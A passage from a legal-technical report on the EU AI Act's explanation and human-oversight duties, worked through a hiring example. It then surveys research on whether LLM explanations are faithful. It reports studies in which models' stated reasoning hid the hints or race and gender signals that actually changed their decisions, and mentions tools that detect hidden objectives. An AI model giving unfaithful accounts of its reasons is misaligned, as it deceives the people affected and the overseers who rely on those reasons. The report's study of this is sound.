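The most defensible interpretation probably lies between the two, close to Hacker's concession. Where a person weighed the case, the main elements are that person's reasons. Where the deployer simply adopted the output, it has few reasons of its own, and an explanation that stops at the score leaves out most of what decided the case. Ana was rejected because of a cut-off and a number that came from the model, so the employer would have to say something about how the software arrived at that number. This fits a rule of thumb from the legal scholar Gerrit Hornung, endorsed by Hospes and colleagues, that the more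 serious the expected harm, the more the explanation must contain. Hospes and colleagues add that the explanation need not be complete, since an account of numerous parameters would be harder to understand. It is a separate question how accurately a short explanation can account for a general-purpose model's output.

### What data protection law leaves for Article 86

Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This right applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Unlike Article 86, however, it requires personal data and, in principle, a decision made without real human involvement.

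Two judgments have widened the GDPR right. In one of them, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Having a person sign off on the final decision is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what a person must be told about an automated assessment. A woman who wanted a mobile phone contract had been rated a poor credit risk, and the company that held the data refused to explain the rating, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. According to BEUC, the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation of the specific decision. The company had to set out, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach the result, in enough detail for the woman to exercise her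 other rights. Hospes and colleagues report that the Court also found that EU law does not allow national rules to exclude access, as a general rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. They think the same probably applies to Article 86, in which case Ana's employer could not withhold all information from her on the ground that the software is confidential.

BEUC argues that the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet* also defines what Article 86 requires, because the GDPR provision interpreted in that case and Article 86 both concern a right to explanation, require something "meaningful", and exist so that people can use their rights. The last point is somewhat persuasive. The textual comparison is less convincing, because the GDPR provision expressly requires information about the "logic involved" in automated decisions and Article 86 does not.

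The judgment may also narrow Article 86, because paragraph 3 applies the article only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Dirutigliano and Baldini regard the GDPR and Article 86 rights as complementary, but they warn that the Court may have left Article 86 with almost no effect. Annex III systems nearly always process personal data, so if the GDPR provides a full right to an explanation, it displaces Article 86 in nearly all cases. The notable exception is a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved.

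Hospes and colleagues argue that the GDPR does not displace Article 86 so easily, because paragraph 3 applies only where another law provides the same right, and the GDPR does not expressly require a company to explain the system's role in the procedure. They admit that the drafting history weakens their argument, since the negotiators replaced Parliament's statement that the rights were independent with the present clause. BEUC notes that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR explanation does, though it also describes the laws as complementary. The words "only to the extent" suggest a compromise in which Article 86 supplies whatever the GDPR leaves out.

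The overlap with the GDPR is also a better argument for reading "on the basis of" broadly than the status of recitals is. After *SCHUFA*, the GDPR covers decisions that draw strongly on an automated score. If Article 86 covered only decisions based *mainly* on the output, it would apply to almost the same cases as the GDPR, and paragraph 3 would remove most of them from Article 86. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision with almost no effect, so they have good reason to accept that the output need only be relevant to the decision.

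If this is right, Ana's best claim to the reasons for her score is under the GDPR. The employer relied only on the score, so the score is probably an automated decision, and she can ask how the software produced it. She may be able to use Article 86 to learn what the recruiter did and did not do. Marek probably has to rely on Article 86 alone, because the recruiter read his application and made her own judgement. On the narrow reading, the employer need only tell him that the software shortlisted him and that the recruiter found his project experience too thin. On the wide reading, it must also explain why the model drew attention to his project experience.

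## What must a human overseer be able to do under Article 14?

Unlike Ana, Marek was rejected by a recruiter who had read his application and made up her own mind. Article 14 is supposed to make that kind of judgement possible for every high-risk system. It requires the provider to supply a system that a competent person could oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint such a person.

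Under Article 14, an overseer mainly needs to know where the system tends to fail and to have the power to overrule or stop it. Most of the article's requirements do not involve following the system's reasoning. The possible exception is the provision on being able to "correctly interpret" the output, which Spain's AI supervision agency reads more strictly than the wording seems to require.

### The aim of oversight and the choice of measures

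Article 14(1) requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, including through suitable "human-machine interface tools", which for the recruiter are the software's screens and controls. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats effectiveness as the legal standard, so a provider has not done enough if it warns overseers about a problem but never checks whether the warnings work. The same argument would apply to an override button that nobody uses.

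Under paragraph 2, oversight should deal in particular with risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Part of the recruiter's job is therefore to catch problems that the provider's testing missed, usually with less time and information than the provider had.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Ana's software formally makes only recommendations, which suggests little autonomy, but its score determined the outcome of 950 applications. A provider that knows its customers use scores this way should probably do more, such as making the recruiter look at a sample of low-scoring applications before she can reject a batch.

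Providers must build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible". The specialist company could argue that it cannot build a tool for interpreting another company's closed model, and ask the employer to check results by hand instead. It would still have to comply with paragraph 1. If neither kind of measure makes effective oversight possible, the system does not comply, and Article 14 has no exemption for systems that are too opaque to oversee.

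### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Providers must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. In its non-binding summary, the European Commission shortens the list to monitoring, interpreting and overriding the system, and being aware of possible over-reliance.

| The overseer must be able to | What this mainly requires |
|---|---|
| (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing its limits and error patterns |
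| (b) remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Knowing one's own likely errors, and the system's |
| (c) correctly interpret its output | Knowing what the output means; on a strict reading, following the reasoning |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act, and enough knowledge to see when |
| (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Power to act |

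**Understanding capacities and limitations.** The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final text changed this to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Full understanding would probably have been impossible with a general-purpose model, because even its developer does not know everything it can do or how it might fail. "Properly" seems to mean as much understanding as the task needs. "Relevant" limits what overseers must understand, so a recruiter using hiring software should know how it treats career gaps or foreign degrees, but need not know how well the same model writes computer code.

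Both versions concern what the system can and cannot do, and neither mentions its reasoning, so the change makes less allowance for opacity than it may appear to. If somebody has tested for it, a recruiter can learn that the software underrates applicants with foreign degrees even when nobody knows why it does so.

The word "relevant" probably weakens the requirement most, because the provider is the first to decide which capacities and limitations are relevant. If the specialist company never tested its software on people returning from parental leave, its instructions will not list that as a weakness. Paragraph 4(a) partly makes up for this by also requiring that overseers can detect "unexpected performance", which includes failures nobody has listed. But the recruiter can only detect failures in the applications she sees. If she reads the 50 highest-scoring ones, she may notice weak applicants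 whom the software overrated, but not strong applicants whose scores were too low to reach her.

**Interpreting the output.** Interpreting a score of 61 could mean knowing what it stands for, or knowing why the system gave it to Ana. Article 13, the provider's transparency duty, favours the first meaning. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, with separate entries for information "relevant to explain" the output and information that enables deployers to "interpret" it. Both entries would hardly be needed if interpreting an output already meant explaining it. Both apply only "where applicable", so the legislators seem to have expected that some high-risk systems would have no means of explaining their outputs. Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those "available".

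Article 13(1) can also support the strict reading. It requires the system's *operation* to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output, which suggests they need to know something about how the system produces it. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports the view of Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, that oversight will be challenging, regardless of training, if the system's decision-making is not understandable. Kutterer thought the Act might push developers to research the problem. Her view is reasonable as a prediction about practice, but the word "sufficiently" leaves a provider plenty of room to argue that its system is transparent enough.

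Even the modest reading takes some work to satisfy with a general-purpose model. A score from the older software that counted shared keywords had a definite meaning. When a language model is told to rate an application out of 100, the number might be a comparison with the job description, a guess at what a recruiter would think, or neither, and the same application might get 61 today and 68 tomorrow. The provider would have to find out what the scores correspond to, perhaps by having recruiters read several hundred applications without seeing the scores and then counting how many they would shortlist at each score level. The provider can do this without access to the model's weights.

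**Overriding and stopping.** The recruiter can use the powers in (d) and (e) without understanding the model. She must be able to ignore Ana's score of 61, replace it with her own assessment, or undo a rejection that she based on it. An employer that forbade her to invite anyone below the cut-off would deny her the authority that Article 26(2) requires. She also needs a reason to open Ana's application, which the power to override does not give her.

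Stopping recruitment software is easier than stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation. The "safe state" the article requires would presumably mean that rejections stop going out and applications stay available for people to read. But with 1,000 applications waiting and one recruiter, the employer may be reluctant to let her use the stop button.

### The two-person check for remote biometric identification

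Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing, for example, faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is the most concrete oversight measure in the article, and it suits an opaque system well because the two people can compare the photographs themselves without knowing how the software found the match. Ana's score has no comparable evidence to check it against, since two recruiters could read her CV and reasonably disagree.

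The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm. When police search recorded material, Article 26(10) still forbids them to rely solely on the system's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

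The provider passes on its knowledge mainly through the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must cover the system's expected accuracy, known circumstances that may reduce it, foreseeable risks, and the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. They must also cover performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

Article 26 requires deployers to appoint and support competent overseers, follow the instructions for use, and monitor how the system operates. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, but they must still appoint overseers.

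Neither article specifies how much time an overseer needs per case. "Necessary support" could include time, but the text on the European Commission's page also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. The amount of review required therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If they told the employer to have someone read 100 randomly chosen low-scoring applications for each vacancy, Article 26(1) would oblige it to do so. If they only recommended "appropriate human review", the employer could claim that the recruiter's 50 applications were enough. The specialist company has a commercial reason to keep its instructions undemanding, because its customers buy the software to save time.

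Article 4 deals with staff's general knowledge of AI, which the Act calls AI literacy, and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure this literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The legislators reasoned in recital 8 that the stricter duty did not suit all organisations and burdened smaller companies in particular.

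The softer wording should eventually matter little for overseers of high-risk systems, because the Omnibus left Article 26(2) unchanged, and assigning an overseer who lacks the necessary competence will still breach it. But Article 26 doesn't start to apply to recruitment software until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's only training duty for Ana's employer is in Article 4, and a short online course might satisfy it even if the recruiter learned nothing.

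### What "awareness" of automation bias requires

Paragraph 4(b) requires that overseers be enabled "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. The clause was already in the Commission's 2021 draft, but the legislative history explains little about why the drafters chose this bias. A European Parliament opinion referred to experiments on automation bias, but the final recitals do not mention them.

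Laux and Ruschemeier think the clause requires more than a warning in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They see a considerable risk that providers will stop at a warning. In their view, providers should take measures, chosen case by case, that make over-reliance less likely. As precedents, they describe US proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in courts, which include reminders in the software, a slower pace of work, simpler tasks and records that could reveal a pattern in someone's decisions. In Ana's case, just before the recruiter rejects 950 people, the software could remind her how often it misjudges applicants.

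The clause applies to providers, but many causes of automation bias are outside their control. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer controls most of the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers must also enable awareness to the extent that they control the causes, because Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence and support, which should be interpreted together with Article 14. The text permits this interpretation, and without it the clause would not address the main problem in Ana's case, that her employer gave one recruiter 1,000 applications.

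A stronger duty could also do harm. A provider worried about fines might design software that constantly warns users to doubt its results, and recruiters might then ignore good recommendations as well as bad ones. People already tend to trust an algorithm less than a person even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Article 14 does not mention the risk of trusting a system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred occasional human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines, but those mistakes would harm applicants too.

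### Why a breach is hard to prove

Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, so an authority would probably have to look for its effects. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if providers and deployers must actually make overseers aware, automation bias could be evidence that they failed. But one bad decision rarely shows bias, since people make mistakes for many reasons, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. No standard test for automation bias exists for use in court, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the practical approach is for experts to review the overseers' working conditions, including what they were told and the time stamps on their decisions.

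Proof also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants get interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law, which relies less on statistics than on context, may support her. If she leaves the result alone, it is unclear whether she trusted the tool too much or applied the law correctly. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have removed the difference, so the figures are weak evidence of either.

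These difficulties are less serious when nobody reviewed anything. If the logs showed that the recruiter rejected 950 applications at once without opening them, an authority would not need psychological evidence to find that she had not reviewed them. Marek's case is much harder. The recruiter read his application after seeing the model's comment about his thin project experience, and no log can show whether she would have thought the same without it. The logs may also no longer exist, because Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep them only for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

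Laux and Ruschemeier identify two further limits. First, the clause does not apply to a system that qualifies for an Article 6(3) exemption, even though people may defer to a tool that is only supposed to check their finished work. They propose that providers consider automation bias before claiming an exemption. Second, an employer that complies with Articles 14 and 26 can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the *SCHUFA* test does not depend on how well the overseer understood the risk of relying on the output.

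### Official guidance and the European standard

The most detailed official guidance on Article 14 that this report covers comes from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025). Its guideline explains the article paragraph by paragraph, using an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid as examples. It came out of a Spanish pilot project for testing AI under regulatory supervision and is not binding. It predates the Omnibus, and AESIA has said it will update the guideline.

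Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, and the deployer uses it in a test environment to see whether staff notice. This avoids part of the problem of proof because the right answer is already known. The employer could have the software give a well-qualified applicant a score of 20 and check whether the recruiter notices. The method is less informative about a general-purpose model's real mistakes, which may be subtler than the planted ones, and people may be more alert when they know they are being tested.

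AESIA also recommends that in high-risk uses a person usually validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend reviewing actions afterwards, because the harm may be hard to undo. The batch rejection clearly would not follow this recommendation. But an employer that made its recruiter approve 1,000 scores one at a time would save little time unless she did it carelessly, which would add little protection.

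The guideline is strictest about reasoning. AESIA says effective oversight requires a design that lets people interpret the system's "reasoning mechanisms and results". In the public aid example, the system must be able to give families the reasons for a refusal and the conditions under which it would have accepted them. A program that applies income limits can realistically do this. Ana's software could easily write such an explanation, but the explanation might not be true. If an authority enforced AESIA's standard literally, systems built on general-purpose models would have great difficulty complying. However, the wording of Article 14 does not clearly support that standard, and the guideline does not mention general-purpose models, so the agency may not have considered the consequences for them.

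A European standard will probably influence providers more. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft harmonised standards on human oversight, among other subjects. Such a standard can give providers that follow it a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. AESIA's guideline refers to a draft part that combined logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, that part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and oversight now has a separate part, prEN 18229-3.

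The German standards body DIN published a draft of this part in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Comments are due by 7 October 2026, so providers do not yet have a final text. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, which suggests DIN is more willing than AESIA to accept checks after the event. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and has a clause on situations where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time.

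Laux and Ruschemeier thought that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but that standards bodies would be reluctant to require it everywhere. The DIN draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, but that clause and the one on awareness together take up about a page at most. Laux and Ruschemeier also wanted the standard to refer to current research, so that providers' duties would change with the evidence, and to hold deployers accountable too. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Deployers may therefore get less help from it. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers general guidance on human oversight.

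The European Commission has not yet issued guidelines on Article 14. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission intends to follow them with guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers.

No heading in the draft European standard mentions general-purpose models. This is partly defensible, because Article 14 applies to the finished system and a provider can test that system whichever model it runs on. But the omission leaves open what overseers must relearn when the underlying model changes. AESIA comes closest to an answer in its insulin pump example, where it says training should pay special attention to the introduction of a new version of the data or the model. Before anyone could retrain Ana's recruiter, the specialist company would have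 to find out how the new model's errors differ from the old one's.

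## Can anyone establish why a general-purpose model gave a particular output?

Nobody can yet fully explain why a general-purpose model gave Ana a score of 61. Someone with access to the same model can often establish something narrower, such as whether the two-year gap in her CV lowered the score. This difference matters on the wide reading of Article 86, because the employer would have to explain the output itself.

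An explanation of one output could come from the reasons the model writes, from scores that estimate how much each part of the input contributed, from study of the model's internal calculations, or from running the case again with altered inputs. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it names the factors that actually produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so Ana could not tell from the text whether hers was faithful.

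### The reasons the model writes

A language model generates text in small pieces, and each piece depends on the text before it. If Ana's software asks for the score first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons cannot have influenced the score of 61. If it asks the model to write out reasoning steps before the score, a format known as chain of thought, those steps can influence the score, but so can everything else in the application, including details that do not appear in the steps.

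*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. Suppose the paragraph about Ana gives limited project experience as the reason. If the model also marked her down for the gap, the explanation is incomplete and might hide discrimination. If her project experience made no difference, the explanation is unsound and might lead her to take a course that would not help.

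Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers often plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues like this swayed models without appearing in the reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answers changed, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks.

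In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. These rates are higher than Anthropic's, even for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies and scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition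 of acknowledgement. A second automated judge put the overall rate at 82.6% on the same cases, so none of these percentages should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

Acknowledgement rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a false reminder that they had chosen the same answer before in only 35.5%. The higher figure is probably a poor guide to recruitment, because an applicant's name or career gap does not much resemble a rule violation.

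Young also searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The method is cruder than the main test, but the gap is large:

| Model | Hint appears in the reasoning | Hint appears in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
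| Average of all 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, the paragraph of reasons that the software shows the recruiter is a final answer, so an employer that keeps only this paragraph keeps the less informative text.

### Does leaving a factor out make the reasons unfaithful?

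Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint test is too harsh. They argue that any account in words has to compress an enormous calculation, so a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. They ran the test on three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful. They then examined these failures with other tests, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

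They also sampled the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentioned the hint. With 16 explanations, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model given the professor hint. Sampling more explanations helped little when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual markings.

It is fair to distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, but the sampling result helps Ana less than it may seem to. If a model mentions the real cause in one run out of five, the chance that at least one of 16 independent runs mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. Ana's software ran only once and kept one paragraph. An applicant who wants to know whether a career break counted against her also needs an explanation that is complete on that point.

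Others defend models' own explanations on more practical grounds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that a model's explanation helps other models predict how it will answer related questions. About 7% of the explanations from the most capable models led every predictor to the wrong answer, compared with about 15% for small models. Explanations that are useful on average could still be worth having, but the employer would not know whether the explanation in Ana's case was among the misleading 7%.

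*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, doubts that models' explanations of their own outputs reflect genuine introspection, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. The doubt about introspection has some experimental support. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. A model with a private view of its own workings should have had an advantage. However, the models were small, and earlier studies of this question disagree.

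### Stated reasons in hiring decisions

Recruitment allows a more direct check, because researchers can measure bias and then look for it in the stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide whom to interview, using résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. Differences in interview rates were close to zero with simple prompts, but grew to as much as 12% when the prompts included realistic detail, such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

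None of the stated reasons mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three models for keywords and had another model review it. They also examined the 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at length, changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged the signal. These are 2025 models, and later ones may do better, but it is hard to attribute the omission to shortening the explanation, since one word would have been enough to mention race or gender.

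Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors across seven models. For hiring, they used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. A language model proposed factors that might matter, and the software produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers then counted the applications that the tested model accepted only with the factor and those it accepted only without it. They reported a hidden bias if the counts differed by more than chance would explain and the tested model cited the factor in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

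The hidden biases in hiring were small, between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. Most concerned gender or race, in the same direction as in the earlier study, and one model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish. In 23 of the other 68 combinations of model and factor, the model cited the factor, so the stated reasons had some value. The remaining 45 either showed no significant effect or were not tested. When a model left out a factor that had an effect, that factor was usually one that matters in a discrimination claim.

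An effect of three percentage points across 1,336 applications is a net change of about 40 decisions. This is good evidence that the system treats groups differently, but it does not show whether the decision on Ana's application was one of those that changed.

### Supplying what the model claims is missing

If a model rejects someone for lacking something, we can test that reason by adding the missing thing and asking again. Rastogi (2026) did this with six small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. In one case, a model ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with the year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead did not change the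 model's original choice.

The overall results were less clear. When three of the models chose among four options, the missing fact changed their choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. In cases where only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The other three models showed no reliable difference, and neither did the first three when they had six options. A model's stated reason therefore sometimes affects its choice as it appears to, but nobody should assume that it does.

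Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the information reported as missing. This error is the easiest to catch because it takes no knowledge of the model. Marek's recruiter can check whether his CV lists more projects than the paragraph suggests.

### Do some groups get worse explanations?

An employer might treat all applicants alike and still give some of them worse explanations of its decisions. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this problem, using 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's name or other demographic signal. Veldanda compared the length, tone, certainty, reading level and number of distinct reasons in the explanations.

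The study reports statistically significant disparities on all eight of its measures, but this main result is weak because Veldanda tested whether the absolute difference between the two explanations was greater than zero. Absolute differences cannot be negative, so almost any variation in wording passes the test. Explanations for two men with different names might also have passed, and the study has no such comparison.

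The few differences with a direction are more informative. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men's, with more distinct reasons. Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, although this result is based on 40 pairs from only eight scenarios. The differences by race were not significant. No people rated the explanations, so it is unclear whether anyone would have found the shorter ones less useful.

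Telling two of the models to treat everyone equally, or to ignore personal characteristics, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or style. Individual cases may also be worse than the averages suggest. One model, Qwen3 32B, occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation.

Veldanda gave the models the decision and asked them only to justify it. For one of the measures, he then asked the same model to justify the opposite decision about the same person, and he got a text to compare in all but four cases, which failed because of technical errors. For Ana, this also means that a well-written justification is not evidence that a model made the decision, or made it for the reasons given.

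### Scores for each part of the input

Attribution methods assign each part of the input a share of the output. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, class them among "local" explanations, which deal with one output, as opposed to research on how the whole model works. A popular method is SHAP. It starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the input features:

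f(x) = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d + average output

f(x) is the output for one person, and each Φ is the contribution of one feature. The method calculates a feature's contribution by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the change in output when that feature is added. The result is calculated from the model's behaviour rather than from the model's written explanation of it.

The averaging can mislead. Suppose Ana's CV shows a foreign degree as well as the gap, and that her employer tries all four combinations. These invented figures are average scores over many runs:

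| | Foreign degree | Local degree |
|---|---|---|
| With the gap | 61 | 73 |
| Without the gap | 75 | 77 |

The CV scores 77 with neither the gap nor the foreign degree. Adding the gap lowers the score by 4 points if it is added first and by 14 if it is added after the foreign degree, so its contribution is the average, −9. The foreign degree lowers the score by 2 or 12 points, so its contribution is −7. Together they account for the 16 points between 77 and 61, the score with both. But if the employer tells Ana that the gap lowered her score by 9 points, she will conclude that she would have scored 70 without it and still missed the cut-off of 74. In fact she would have averaged 75.

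SHAP values can mislead because the model reacts to features in combination. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that SHAP values describe how the output changes with a feature only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature's effect does not depend on the others. In one of its medical examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, although the model's predicted risk for the patient falls as age increases. The contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, change at the same time and outweigh the rise.

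A model that is not additive overall may still be roughly additive among similar cases. Günther and colleagues therefore propose "explanation cards", on which the provider reports how far an explanation holds for similar people and which conclusions a reader may draw. They also give an upper bound on the error of this additive approximation, which grows with the square of the number of features.

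Their results concern models that work on tables of data, with columns such as age and income. The difficulties seem worse for a language model, though this is an inference. If every word of Ana's CV counts as a feature, there are hundreds of features, and their meanings depend on each other. For example, "led" matters differently before "a team of 40" than before "to delays". The employer would also have to choose what counts as an absent word or an average CV, and a different choice would produce different shares. Attribution probably works best for Ana when somebody defines a few meaningful features, such as whole CV entries, and checks their combinations.

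### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing an input, and try to translate them into human concepts. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested three tools for this. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many separate features, each with a short description. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences.

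Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Opus received a record of the behaviour and a claim that a particular edit would alter it. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the record alone or with up to five uses of one tool. The researchers had already run the edits, so they knew whether each claim was true.

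None of the tools improved the predictions, and this was also true with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. This figure covers one tool and behaviours chosen for having a clear cause, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour interpretability can explain. It does suggest that interpretability can currently explain almost nothing for questions like Ana's.

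The result comes from fairly small models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find secrets or hidden objectives that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think such training leaves traces that stand out, whereas an ordinary output depends on something already in the prompt. They tested only tools that read activations, and accept that tracing the model's weights or internal circuits might reveal causes that activations do not.

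A natural-language autoencoder has also suggested believable causes for some odd behaviour. In one case, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because faulty training data had paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases of this kind and found that Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour, without the autoencoder.

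Changing the activations has worked better than reading them. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for inputs signalling each of two racial or gender groups, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction inside the model that represented the characteristic. They then shifted the activations for each new input to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

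This is fairly strong evidence that the model's representation of race or gender caused the gaps. In principle, somebody could score Ana's application with and without the shift. But that requires the model's weights, and her software runs on another company's closed model. The test also works only for characteristics somebody has thought to look for.

### Running the case again with altered inputs

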